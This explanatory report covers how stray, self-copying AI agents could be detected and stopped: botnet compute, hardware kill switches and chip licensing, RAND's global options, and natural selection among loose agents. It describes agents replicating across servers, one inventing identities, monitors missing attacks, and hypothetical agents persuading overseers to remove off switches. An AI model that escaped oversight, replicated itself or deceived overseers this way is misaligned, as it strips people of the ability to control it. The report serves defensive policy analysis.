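Anthropic thinks a fleet of Kimwolf's size could hold 133,000 model copies, but their combined output would be at most that of about 40 H100 GPUs. At the prices Palisade paid, renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour, so a criminal with $4,000 a day could get the same output without hijacking anything.

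At the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic measured for one copy, the whole fleet would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, enough for some 45 million 100-token messages a day. That would be a lot of fraud or spam. But each copy would take more than four minutes to write one message, so it could hardly hold a conversation with a victim, let alone react to a defender changing passwords.

The boxes would probably do more damage as a plain botnet. Kimwolf was involved in record attacks that sent nearly 30 terabits of junk traffic a second, and it didn't need a language model on every box. An agent that controlled the same devices could presumably launch similar attacks. Network companies already know how to fight these, but they couldn't count on an arrest to end attacks run by an agent.

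Forty H100s fit in five ordinary data-centre servers with eight GPUs each. An agent that broke into five of them would have as much computing power as the entire fleet of television boxes, and could use it much faster. Defenders who want to prevent the worst outcomes should therefore protect GPU servers first, even though clearing millions of household devices would look more impressive.

### Which copies are illicit, and under whose law?

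A stray copy of Qwen on a rented server is hard to tell from a lawful one, because it has the same weights and may use the same harness. If an agent broke into a machine, the machine's owner can identify it as stray because he knows he didn't install it. But an agent that rents a server with money its owner gave it before he died hasn't broken into anything, and the hosting company sees only a customer who pays on time.

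Automatic detection would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers running open-weight models, and ten of them are stray agents. A detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about 1,010 alerts, of which 1,000 would be false. The company couldn't just close all those accounts, because some might belong to hospitals. It could ask for a person to contact it and verify each account, which would expose many abandoned agents. That check would be less reliable against an agent like Mythos 5, which invented several identities during AISI's July exercise.

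Police work takes longer when it crosses borders. Palisade's chain of copies reached servers in four countries in less than three hours, whereas the Kimwolf case took three friendly governments months and required an extradition warrant. Hosting companies can act faster than police because they can close an account under their own terms of service without waiting for a court. If a host refuses, network operators elsewhere can block its addresses, but that also cuts off its other customers.

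Governments may also disagree about whether an attack comes from a stray agent or another state's weapon. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises by the American research organisation RAND, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack to shape the international response. A government that wrongly blamed another state might retaliate when it should be asking that state for help.

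### RAND's last resorts

If all of this failed and an AI system threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity, the United States might consider drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the country could conceivably carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes an AI far more capable than any agent in the experiments so far, one that has great power over physical systems and doesn't need humans to maintain it.

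The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated in space would send a burst of energy towards the ground, which could induce damaging voltages in electronics. But Vermeer points out that ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and that windowless buildings with metal siding reduce it tenfold. Data centres, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations.

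The pulses would also wreck power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. It's hard to imagine when it would be, since an AI system that could survive without people might recover from the damage before people did.

Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. One approach is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that other networks use to direct traffic, but most of those companies are likely to be outside the United States. Another is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that operate the system's root servers have headquarters in the United States. However, most lookups might keep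 working for about a day from stored records, and software can use numerical addresses directly, as ordinary malware often does.

He thinks physically disconnecting everything would be hopeless because there are over a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important cables could still disrupt most traffic. That would hinder an agent from spreading, but it would not remove any copies, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

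The remaining option is to release software that attacks the agent. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the agent needs, and hunter/killer AI that would find copies and delete them. He rates such tools as relatively more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, though still highly speculative. Defenders could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the agent might have to use whatever machines it could find. But a hunter independent enough to win might also be hard to control. If it copied itself from machine to machine, its makers would need a reliable way to remove it afterwards, which they lacked for the original agent.

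Vermeer assessed only options with global reach, so these verdicts don't cover ordinary measures such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. He thinks these measures would generally be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. Because they would require many companies and governments to act quickly, he urges those companies and governments to agree on their plans before a crisis begins.

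## Could a switch in the hardware reach open-weight models?

Most ways of stopping a loose agent require somebody to find its machine and then get the owner or hosting company to act. A switch built into AI chips could avoid both steps. Each chip, wherever it was, would need regular permission from an authority and would shut itself off when that permission ran out. Engineers have described such switches in detail, but no AI chip on sale is known to have one. Even if every new chip had one, the switch would hamper a company training a huge model far more than a loose agent that needs one GPU.

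### A licence that runs out

An early account is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They thought export controls were too weak on their own to keep advanced chips from dangerous users, and proposed adding controls to the chips themselves. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar mechanism, which they called offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a specific design. It relies on firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and works like this:

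1. A regulator writes a licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
3. When the chip starts up, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's name. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any earlier licence, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
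4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until someone supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is just under a week of continuous work.

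In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch for a chip. They point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal telling it to stop. An expiring licence works even on a chip that is offline in an unknown building, because the authority only has to stop issuing licences.

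This makes the switch slow. If chips renew week-long licences at different times, only half will have stopped three and a half days after renewals end. By then, an agent as quick as Palisade's could have copied itself dozens of times. Owners might also have saved up unused licences, although the regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its last one before issuing the next. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a brief network failure could then halt lawful work everywhere.

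Expiry offers some protection against neglect. If a man dies and leaves an agent running on his own GPU, nobody may be there to renew the licence. However, Petrie expects owners to automate most of the renewal process, and automatic renewals would continue after the owner's death. A hosting company would renew the licences for all its servers, including one running a forgotten agent.

### Checking where a chip is and what it runs

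A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Petrie and colleagues say the result is usually precise only to the level of a country. The check also depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a different machine near the landmark, and that machine could answer instead.

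Regulators could turn this check into a restriction by requiring the chip to limit its work when it can't reach a landmark. That would make a smuggled chip less useful, but it would do little to stop an agent on a rented server, because the server is where its owner says it is.

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its own state, such as which firmware it is running. Attesting to workloads, the jobs a chip carries out, is more ambitious. It is central to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which Petrie and colleagues describe in a study for the British research agency ARIA. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and have access to all data and instructions passing in either direction.

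The guarantee processor could issue a receipt for each piece of work. When several chips train a model, their processors could combine the receipts into one for the total number of operations, then reduce that to a statement that the total was below some limit. An inspector would learn that the company had kept to the limit without learning how it trained the model.

The same processor could block training runs above a certain size or require a licence for particular kinds of work. Owners might have to install an update every three months or so to keep the chip working. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

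*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risk sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the unsolved engineering problems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEGs is feasible but say it could take several years. Researchers have already prototyped one component, using the encryption hardware in current chips to test a model without showing the tester the weights or the developer the test.

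### Finding one agent among lawful work

Petrie's firmware design can only enable or disable a whole chip. Suppose a stray agent is running on one of a hosting company's 10,000 GPUs and nobody knows which. Withholding every licence would stop the agent, but it would also stop customers' work on the other 9,999.

If defenders know which GPU the agent is on, they can withhold the licence for that GPU alone. But they could usually ask the hosting company to end the process instead. Withholding the licence is most useful when the company refuses, or when someone running an agent at home ignores a court order. The authority could then stop the agent without sending police into the person's home, even in another country. This is an advantage over today's measures, although the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time the licence ran out.

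The alternative is for the chip to recognise what it is running. Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining are a crude precedent, since they had to distinguish mining from other work. Recognising one particular model would be harder. A guarantee processor could calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with a list of banned models. But anyone with the weights can alter one of them very slightly, which produces a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour practically unchanged. A looser comparison might detect this, though it would also have to recognise compressed and fine-tuned versions of the model. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that an agent was stray, since lawful users run the same weights.

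Regulators could instead require chips to run only what an authority has approved. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a specific model, together with its safeguards, as safe to run. They propose this as a guaranteed minimum, so that a chip could still do harmless work after its licence lapsed. As a general rule, it would be far more restrictive, because a researcher who had modified an open-weight model would need permission to run it. Open weights are useful largely because people can modify them freely.

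It's also unclear what a chip could check to reveal an agent's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. They say FlexHEGs could confirm that a model runs under automated monitoring. Such monitoring might catch some misbehaviour, though Anthropic's monitor missed many of the simulated attacks in its test.

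Small agents might not fall under the rules. Petrie and colleagues consider letting small groups of chips run without a current licence, to protect owners from an overbearing regulator. They reason that such a group may be too weak to do anything highly dangerous, or that criminals could get as much computing power elsewhere. An exemption for small groups would almost certainly cover Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one A100. Petrie and colleagues also say that FlexHEGs will probably be effective only at the most compute-intensive frontier of AI.

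### The chips that would have no switch

A new rule would apply first to new chips. Suppose the world has ten million GPUs that could each run an agent, and none has a switch. Every chip made from today has one, and total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If owners retire no old chips, the share of computing power without a switch after *t* years is 1/2.5^*t*. The last column of the table shows the share if owners instead retire a tenth of the old chips each year.

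| Years from now | Total computing power (today = 1) | Share without a switch, no retirement | Old GPUs left, with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 10 million |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 9 million |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16% | 8.1 million |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 7.3 million |
| 5 | 97.7 | 1% | 5.9 million |

The ten million and the retirement rate are illustrations, but the contrast between the last two columns doesn't depend much on them. Growth alone reduces the old chips' share to 16 per cent in two years, without removing any of them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, so a company would struggle to do it if most of the world's computing power required a licence. For an agent that needs one A100, the relevant figure is the number of old GPUs, and millions would remain after five years.

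A firmware update could bring that number down. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the security features Petrie's design requires, and he estimates that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Governments could compel owners to install it, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Someone who planned to launch an uncontrollable agent would avoid the update. It would still help if the agent broke into a law-abiding company's server, because it would then be running on a chip with a switch.

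Consumer hardware is a bigger gap, because top gaming cards can also run Qwen3.6-27B and most proposals deliberately exclude them. Anthropic's experiments with television boxes, though slow, suggest that the gap could eventually extend to devices people don't usually think of as AI hardware.

American rules would also not cover Chinese chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to the Townhall opinion column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The Chinese government could require its own switch, but it would then decide when to use it.

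Owners could also tamper with the chips that do have a switch. Because the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attacks, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit would control an essential function, such as addition or routing data, and would stop performing it when the circuit's own allowance ran out. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an H100, though this design also exists only on paper.

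The design's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. That aim makes sense for stopping a secret billion-dollar training project, because an attack that takes weeks of expert work per chip would be useless at that scale. But someone who wants to launch one agent has to unlock only one chip.

An agent acting without human help could hardly edit a chip's circuits, so it would need a flaw in the firmware, a chip without a switch, or somebody else's licence. A worm that breaks into a company's GPU server, for example, would run on a properly licensed chip, and the licence would be renewed along with all the others until somebody noticed the worm.

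### Who would hold the key

Whoever signs the licences could shut down a large part of the world's computing. In his 2024 paper, Petrie leaves open who should sign them, though he thinks it should probably not be the chipmakers, who might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Petrie and colleagues describe several possibilities for FlexHEGs. If a chip needed a licence from only one of several governments, its owner would lose access only when all of them refused, whereas any one government could stop the chip if all of them had to sign.

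Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours a version of the strict rule. In his essay *d/acc* (January 2025), he says that if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away, he would first support legal liability. If that seemed too weak, he would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware that would let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

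Each week's signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not authorise one company's chips but not another's. Buterin wants this because legal shutdowns tend to acquire exemptions, especially for armed forces. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He deliberately excludes consumer hardware, and expects the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

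Under the growth assumption above, chips with the switch would make up 90 per cent of total computing power after two and a half years and 99 per cent after five. Buterin calls his proposal a temporary stopgap because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. So by the time his pause could remove 99 per cent of computing power, the models that prompted the rule might run on hardware it doesn't cover.

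Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks because of a strike, a technical fault or a quarrel. The chance of at least one missed week in a year is then 1 − 0.99^156, or 79 per cent. If any two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent. However, two bodies would then have to agree to begin a pause, and a thief could defeat it with only two stolen keys. A few weeks' grace might be a better solution, though it would delay every real pause by the same amount.

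Buterin designed the scheme for a near-superintelligent AI that threatens catastrophe, and for that purpose its lack of precision is arguably an advantage. It would be useless against one stray agent, because no international body would halt most of the world's AI hardware to stop an agent from flooding a company with threats. An authority that could switch off a single chip would be much more useful in that case, but it could use the same power against a newspaper or a rival government. Any hardware switch has to compromise between precision and protection from abuse.

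### What Nvidia and China object to

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. Nvidia's GPUs are in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. The company compared the proposal to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It said it preferred optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

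Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys so that it could read messages when needed. Security researchers found flaws in the system, and Nvidia says that government access undermined users' confidence.

The comparison is only partly fair. The holder of a Clipper key could read people's messages, whereas someone who signs chip licences learns nothing about the data on the chip. The licensing designs are also public, so Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors does not apply to them. Petrie answers the single-point-of-failure objection by requiring several independent parties to sign, and by using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all. In his main design the chip stores only public keys, so an attacker who took it apart would find no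 secret to steal.

These measures make licences harder to forge, but they are less convincing against an attacker who wants chips to stop working. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. He recommends backups in several countries and licences that last for days, so that officials could deliver new ones by satellite or carry them on storage devices if the network failed. A hospital would still depend on a system it doesn't control. Exempting medical equipment and other small installations would solve most of that problem, but would leave more hardware for a stray agent to use.

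China objected to who would control such a switch. In the summer of 2025, Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume. The Chinese internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia denied. The dispute shows how buyers may react to the mere suspicion of a switch under American control.

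Petrie and colleagues would try to win that trust by publishing the full design and letting rival states take apart random samples of chips. Rules could require approval from several major states, which would make it hard for any one of them to pursue its own political aims. They admit that a worldwide system for controlling computing power "would have significant potential for abuse". Their answer also assumes that the United States and China would agree to share control, whereas current American proposals are meant to keep chips away from China.

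A mandate might also push customers towards chips without a switch. The Townhall column makes this argument with a case from 1998, when its author voted in Congress to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. If buyers of AI chips turned to similar alternatives, the switch would cover a shrinking share of the market. The strength of this objection depends on whether Chinese chips are good enough to replace Nvidia's, which Huawei's growing sales make more plausible than before.

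*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends location checks and periodic authorisation for chips. It answers critics who expect too much from these controls by saying that they are meant only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to be perfectly secure. That is a good reply about smuggling, where every disabled chip is a gain, but a weaker one about an agent that can copy itself, which may need only a few of the chips that the controls miss.

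### What exists, and what Congress is about to require

The closest thing to these proposals in use is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends data about the GPUs' activity, health and location to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also verify that the hardware is genuine and unaltered, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can't disable anything. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

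Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol in its tracking system if they want official partner status. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a fifth of what Huawei shipped in six months.

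Fleet Intelligence might help defenders a little in detecting an intruder. It records how busy each GPU is, so a company could notice that a machine it believed to be idle was working all night. This assumes that somebody looks at the data and that the intruder hasn't interfered with the monitoring program.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, is also mainly about smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it required tracking technology and left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling, and that the Commerce Department may waive some rules if they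 would harm American competitiveness.

The committee's text requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but defines the term so broadly that periodic visits by auditors would qualify. Commerce would choose the method and have up to a year after enactment to impose it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections need to be unannounced, because otherwise a smuggler can move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the concern is reasonable. In a smuggling case brought in March, American prosecutors alleged that the defendants had used replica servers to fool inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026).

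The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

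By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed from lawmakers to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one, and the administration could still lobby for changes.

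The Act would require exporters to have some way of knowing whether a chip had gone to a forbidden country, but it would not give anyone a way to stop an agent. It would not apply to chips in the United States, so an agent on a rented server in Ohio would be outside its scope. So would an agent on a server that was allowed to be in Malaysia. At most, the Act could give defenders a better record of which companies abroad hold which chips, so that they would know whom to contact.

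## Would natural selection act on agents that nobody halts?

The earlier removal calculations treated every copy of an agent as equally easy to remove. If copies vary and stay loose for months, the survivors may differ from the copies that defenders caught and may pass on whatever helped them survive, which would be natural selection. There is no known case of this among loose AI agents, but in a laboratory, researchers have produced selection in 25 rounds among agents that all ran on the same unchanging model.

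### Three conditions and an equation

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many offspring they leave. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't require DNA or living things, so a population of programs could meet them.

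The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the same year, splits the change in a trait's frequency into two parts. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, derives a version that suits copies of an agent. Slightly rearranged, it is:

*q*′ − *q* = (E[*r*] − *q*) + Cov(*w*, *r*)/*w̄*

Here *q* is the share of copies that have some trait, such as a tendency to hide network traffic, and *q*′ is the share in the next generation. For each copy, *w* is the expected number of successors, and *r* is the fraction of those successors that have the trait. E[*r*] and *w̄* are the averages of *r* and *w* over all current copies.

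The part in brackets is transmission, the change that would happen if every copy left the same number of successors. It is negative if copies often lose the trait and positive if they often pick it up. The last term, the covariance (Cov), is selection. It is positive when the copies that leave more successors than average also pass the trait on more than average.

Suppose that 1 per cent of copies hide their traffic, always pass the habit on, and leave 10 per cent more successors than the rest. The transmission part is zero. The selection term is just under 0.1 percentage points, so the share goes from 1 to about 1.1 per cent in a generation. That looks negligible, but it compounds. The ratio of hiders to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so the hiders pass half of the population after *t* generations, where

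*t* = ln 99/ln 1.1 ≈ 48

The 48 generations would take about seven weeks if each lasts a day, and eleven months if each lasts a week. Halfway through, the hiders would make up only 9 per cent, and defenders who took a sample then might ignore them. The smaller model in Anthropic's October experiments needed 28 to 51 hours for setup. At that rate, 48 generations would take about two to three and a half months, if finding the next device took no time.

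The example makes it too easy for hiding to spread. It starts with hiders as 1 per cent of the population, whereas a new trait normally starts with one copy. If each copy leaves a random number of successors averaging 1.1 (with a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for such counts), a line that starts with one copy dies out about 82 per cent of the time. The example also assumes perfect inheritance. If more than one in eleven of the hiders' successors lost the habit of hiding, it would stay rare or disappear despite its advantage.

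### What would a copy inherit?

A copy of an agent can inherit its parent's model weights, harness, instructions and any notes. The weights are the hardest of these to change by accident. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses spread at different rates but never mutate. One could argue that the same is true of agents, since a digital copy is exact.

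The objection is largely correct for the weights. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most one in ten billion DNA letters per generation for animal and plant cells. The same rate would alter about 95 of the nearly one trillion bits in the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. Transfer software normally checks a file and resends damaged parts, so the real number should be close to zero. Even if a few random changes did occur, they would be more likely to do nothing or break the model than to help it spread.

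People have made many versions of the popular open-weight models by fine-tuning and compressing them. An uncontrolled population of agents could include several of these versions, and selection could favor the one that spreads best until it replaced the others. The agents' harness, instructions and notes can keep changing after that. The worm that Papernot's group tested in Toronto rewrote its own code after failed attacks, and later copies could carry the new code.

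Such changes need not be random either. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from other bacteria instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. An article on Stuff South Africa describes an argument that a language model could do something similar by predicting which functions it needs to survive, then finding and adding the code. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing and large, designed changes make the process less Darwinian because they tangle the lines of descent. That is a fair point about classification, but an agent that can find and add useful code is, if anything, more worrying than one that depends on random changes.

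Anthropic's October study has the clearest example of inheritance so far. Instances of Qwen3.5-9B, all with the same weights, passed notes from one generation to the next while trying to get the model running on a device. According to Centrum.cz, the setup success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, and the model was learning from its own failures.

In the Price equation, this improvement falls under the transmission term. Later instances did better because they had better notes, and would have done so even if every set of notes had gone to the same number of successors. Selection would require some notes to spread at the expense of others because of their content, and the reported result doesn't show that.

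Notes about setup could determine whether a population of agents grows. In a hypothetical case, a loose copy has time for two attempts at a successor before defenders remove it, and setup is the only obstacle. Without notes it leaves 0.9 successors on average, so its line dies out, but with notes it leaves between 1.2 and 1.7. If lines with and without notes competed for the same devices, selection would raise the share with notes from 1 per cent of the population to half in roughly 7 to 15 generations.

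In an October 2026 experiment that did include competition, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues set up populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of play money. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token they produced.

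The researchers removed any agent that went bankrupt. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In a control condition, no money changed hands and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
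|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, apparently because a model that rewrites a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. This rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but anyone who had seen only the first row might have credited selection with the whole improvement. Anthropic's result with the notes would need a similar control before anyone could attribute part of it to selection.

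The change was also much faster than in the 48-generation example. Under the fines, fewer than one agent per round went bankrupt, so the population turned over only about once. The fines were harsh, and each rewrite could change a prompt a lot. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them that money or bankruptcy existed. An agent therefore doesn't have to want to survive for selection to act on it.

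### Hendrycks and the dog breeders

Most of the debate about evolution and AI concerns products that companies sell, and much of it responds to Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and the pursuit of power may weaken safety measures.
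2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but AI development is not such a case.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with humans. In lecture slides of the same title, Hendrycks (2024) explains "selfish" as "egoistic+nepotistic", so the word also covers agents that favour their own kind.

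The 2023 paper illustrates the argument with a story that Hendrycks calls speculative. Companies give AI agents more decisions because their rivals do the same. Some companies relax an agent's rule from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". That agent has more options than a law-abiding one, so it does better and other companies copy it. Eventually agents persuade their overseers that an off switch is a needless liability. If some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic agents outcompete them.

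Hendrycks also expects evolution to be extremely fast, since an AI could modify its code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. An AI may be able to edit its code that often, but an edit alone doesn't create a successor, and even Palisade's agents needed up to an hour to install one.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems on the market can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. On the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which of them to develop, release and withdraw, and developers try to weed out deceit and power-seeking.

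Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. His first premise needs only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding satisfies, while his second is plausible only for blind selection, where nobody does the choosing. This objection seems right, and it seriously weakens the argument as a prediction about commercial AI. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

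People who select agents for one trait can also get others they didn't choose. In the market that charged for tokens, the researchers priced length but not accuracy, and accuracy collapsed. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. A company that paid attention to its customers would notice if its agents got nine sums in ten wrong, but it might take much longer to notice that its cheapest agents had also become careless about permissions.

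### When nobody does the breeding

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the domestication argument fails for an agent whose reproduction no human controls. They call this "going feral", after animals that escape and breed on their own. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. They add that sufficiently intelligent agents might plan their own evolution. Selection would then no longer be blind, but it isn't obvious that humans would prefer the result.

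The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw nearly the same distinction in a 2026 paper. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites, and parasites of those parasites, evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them, though only inside a sandbox.

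Open-weight models seem to fall between selective breeding and natural selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the trio's objection that open-weight models are easy to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. To the trio, this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops with no central plan, and that many breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

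Boudry adds that people with bad intentions are breeders too, which is true of a criminal who picks the best agent for fraud. But his answer covers only agents that somebody chooses to run. An agent has no breeder if its owner has died or forgotten about it and it pays for its own server or steals one.

A feral agent would at least start out tame. A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. But a model's temperament is easier to change than a dog's, and someone who deliberately launches an agent might well begin by training away its refusals.

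Boudry thinks that, unless somebody programs it in, a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. At one generation a day, a thousand generations take almost three years, so an elaborate new drive would need a population that kept reproducing for years. That gives defenders some time, although a habit that some copies already have could spread in weeks. Defenders can't count on the copies dying out before a new drive evolves, because Conficker shows that software nobody directs can last for years.

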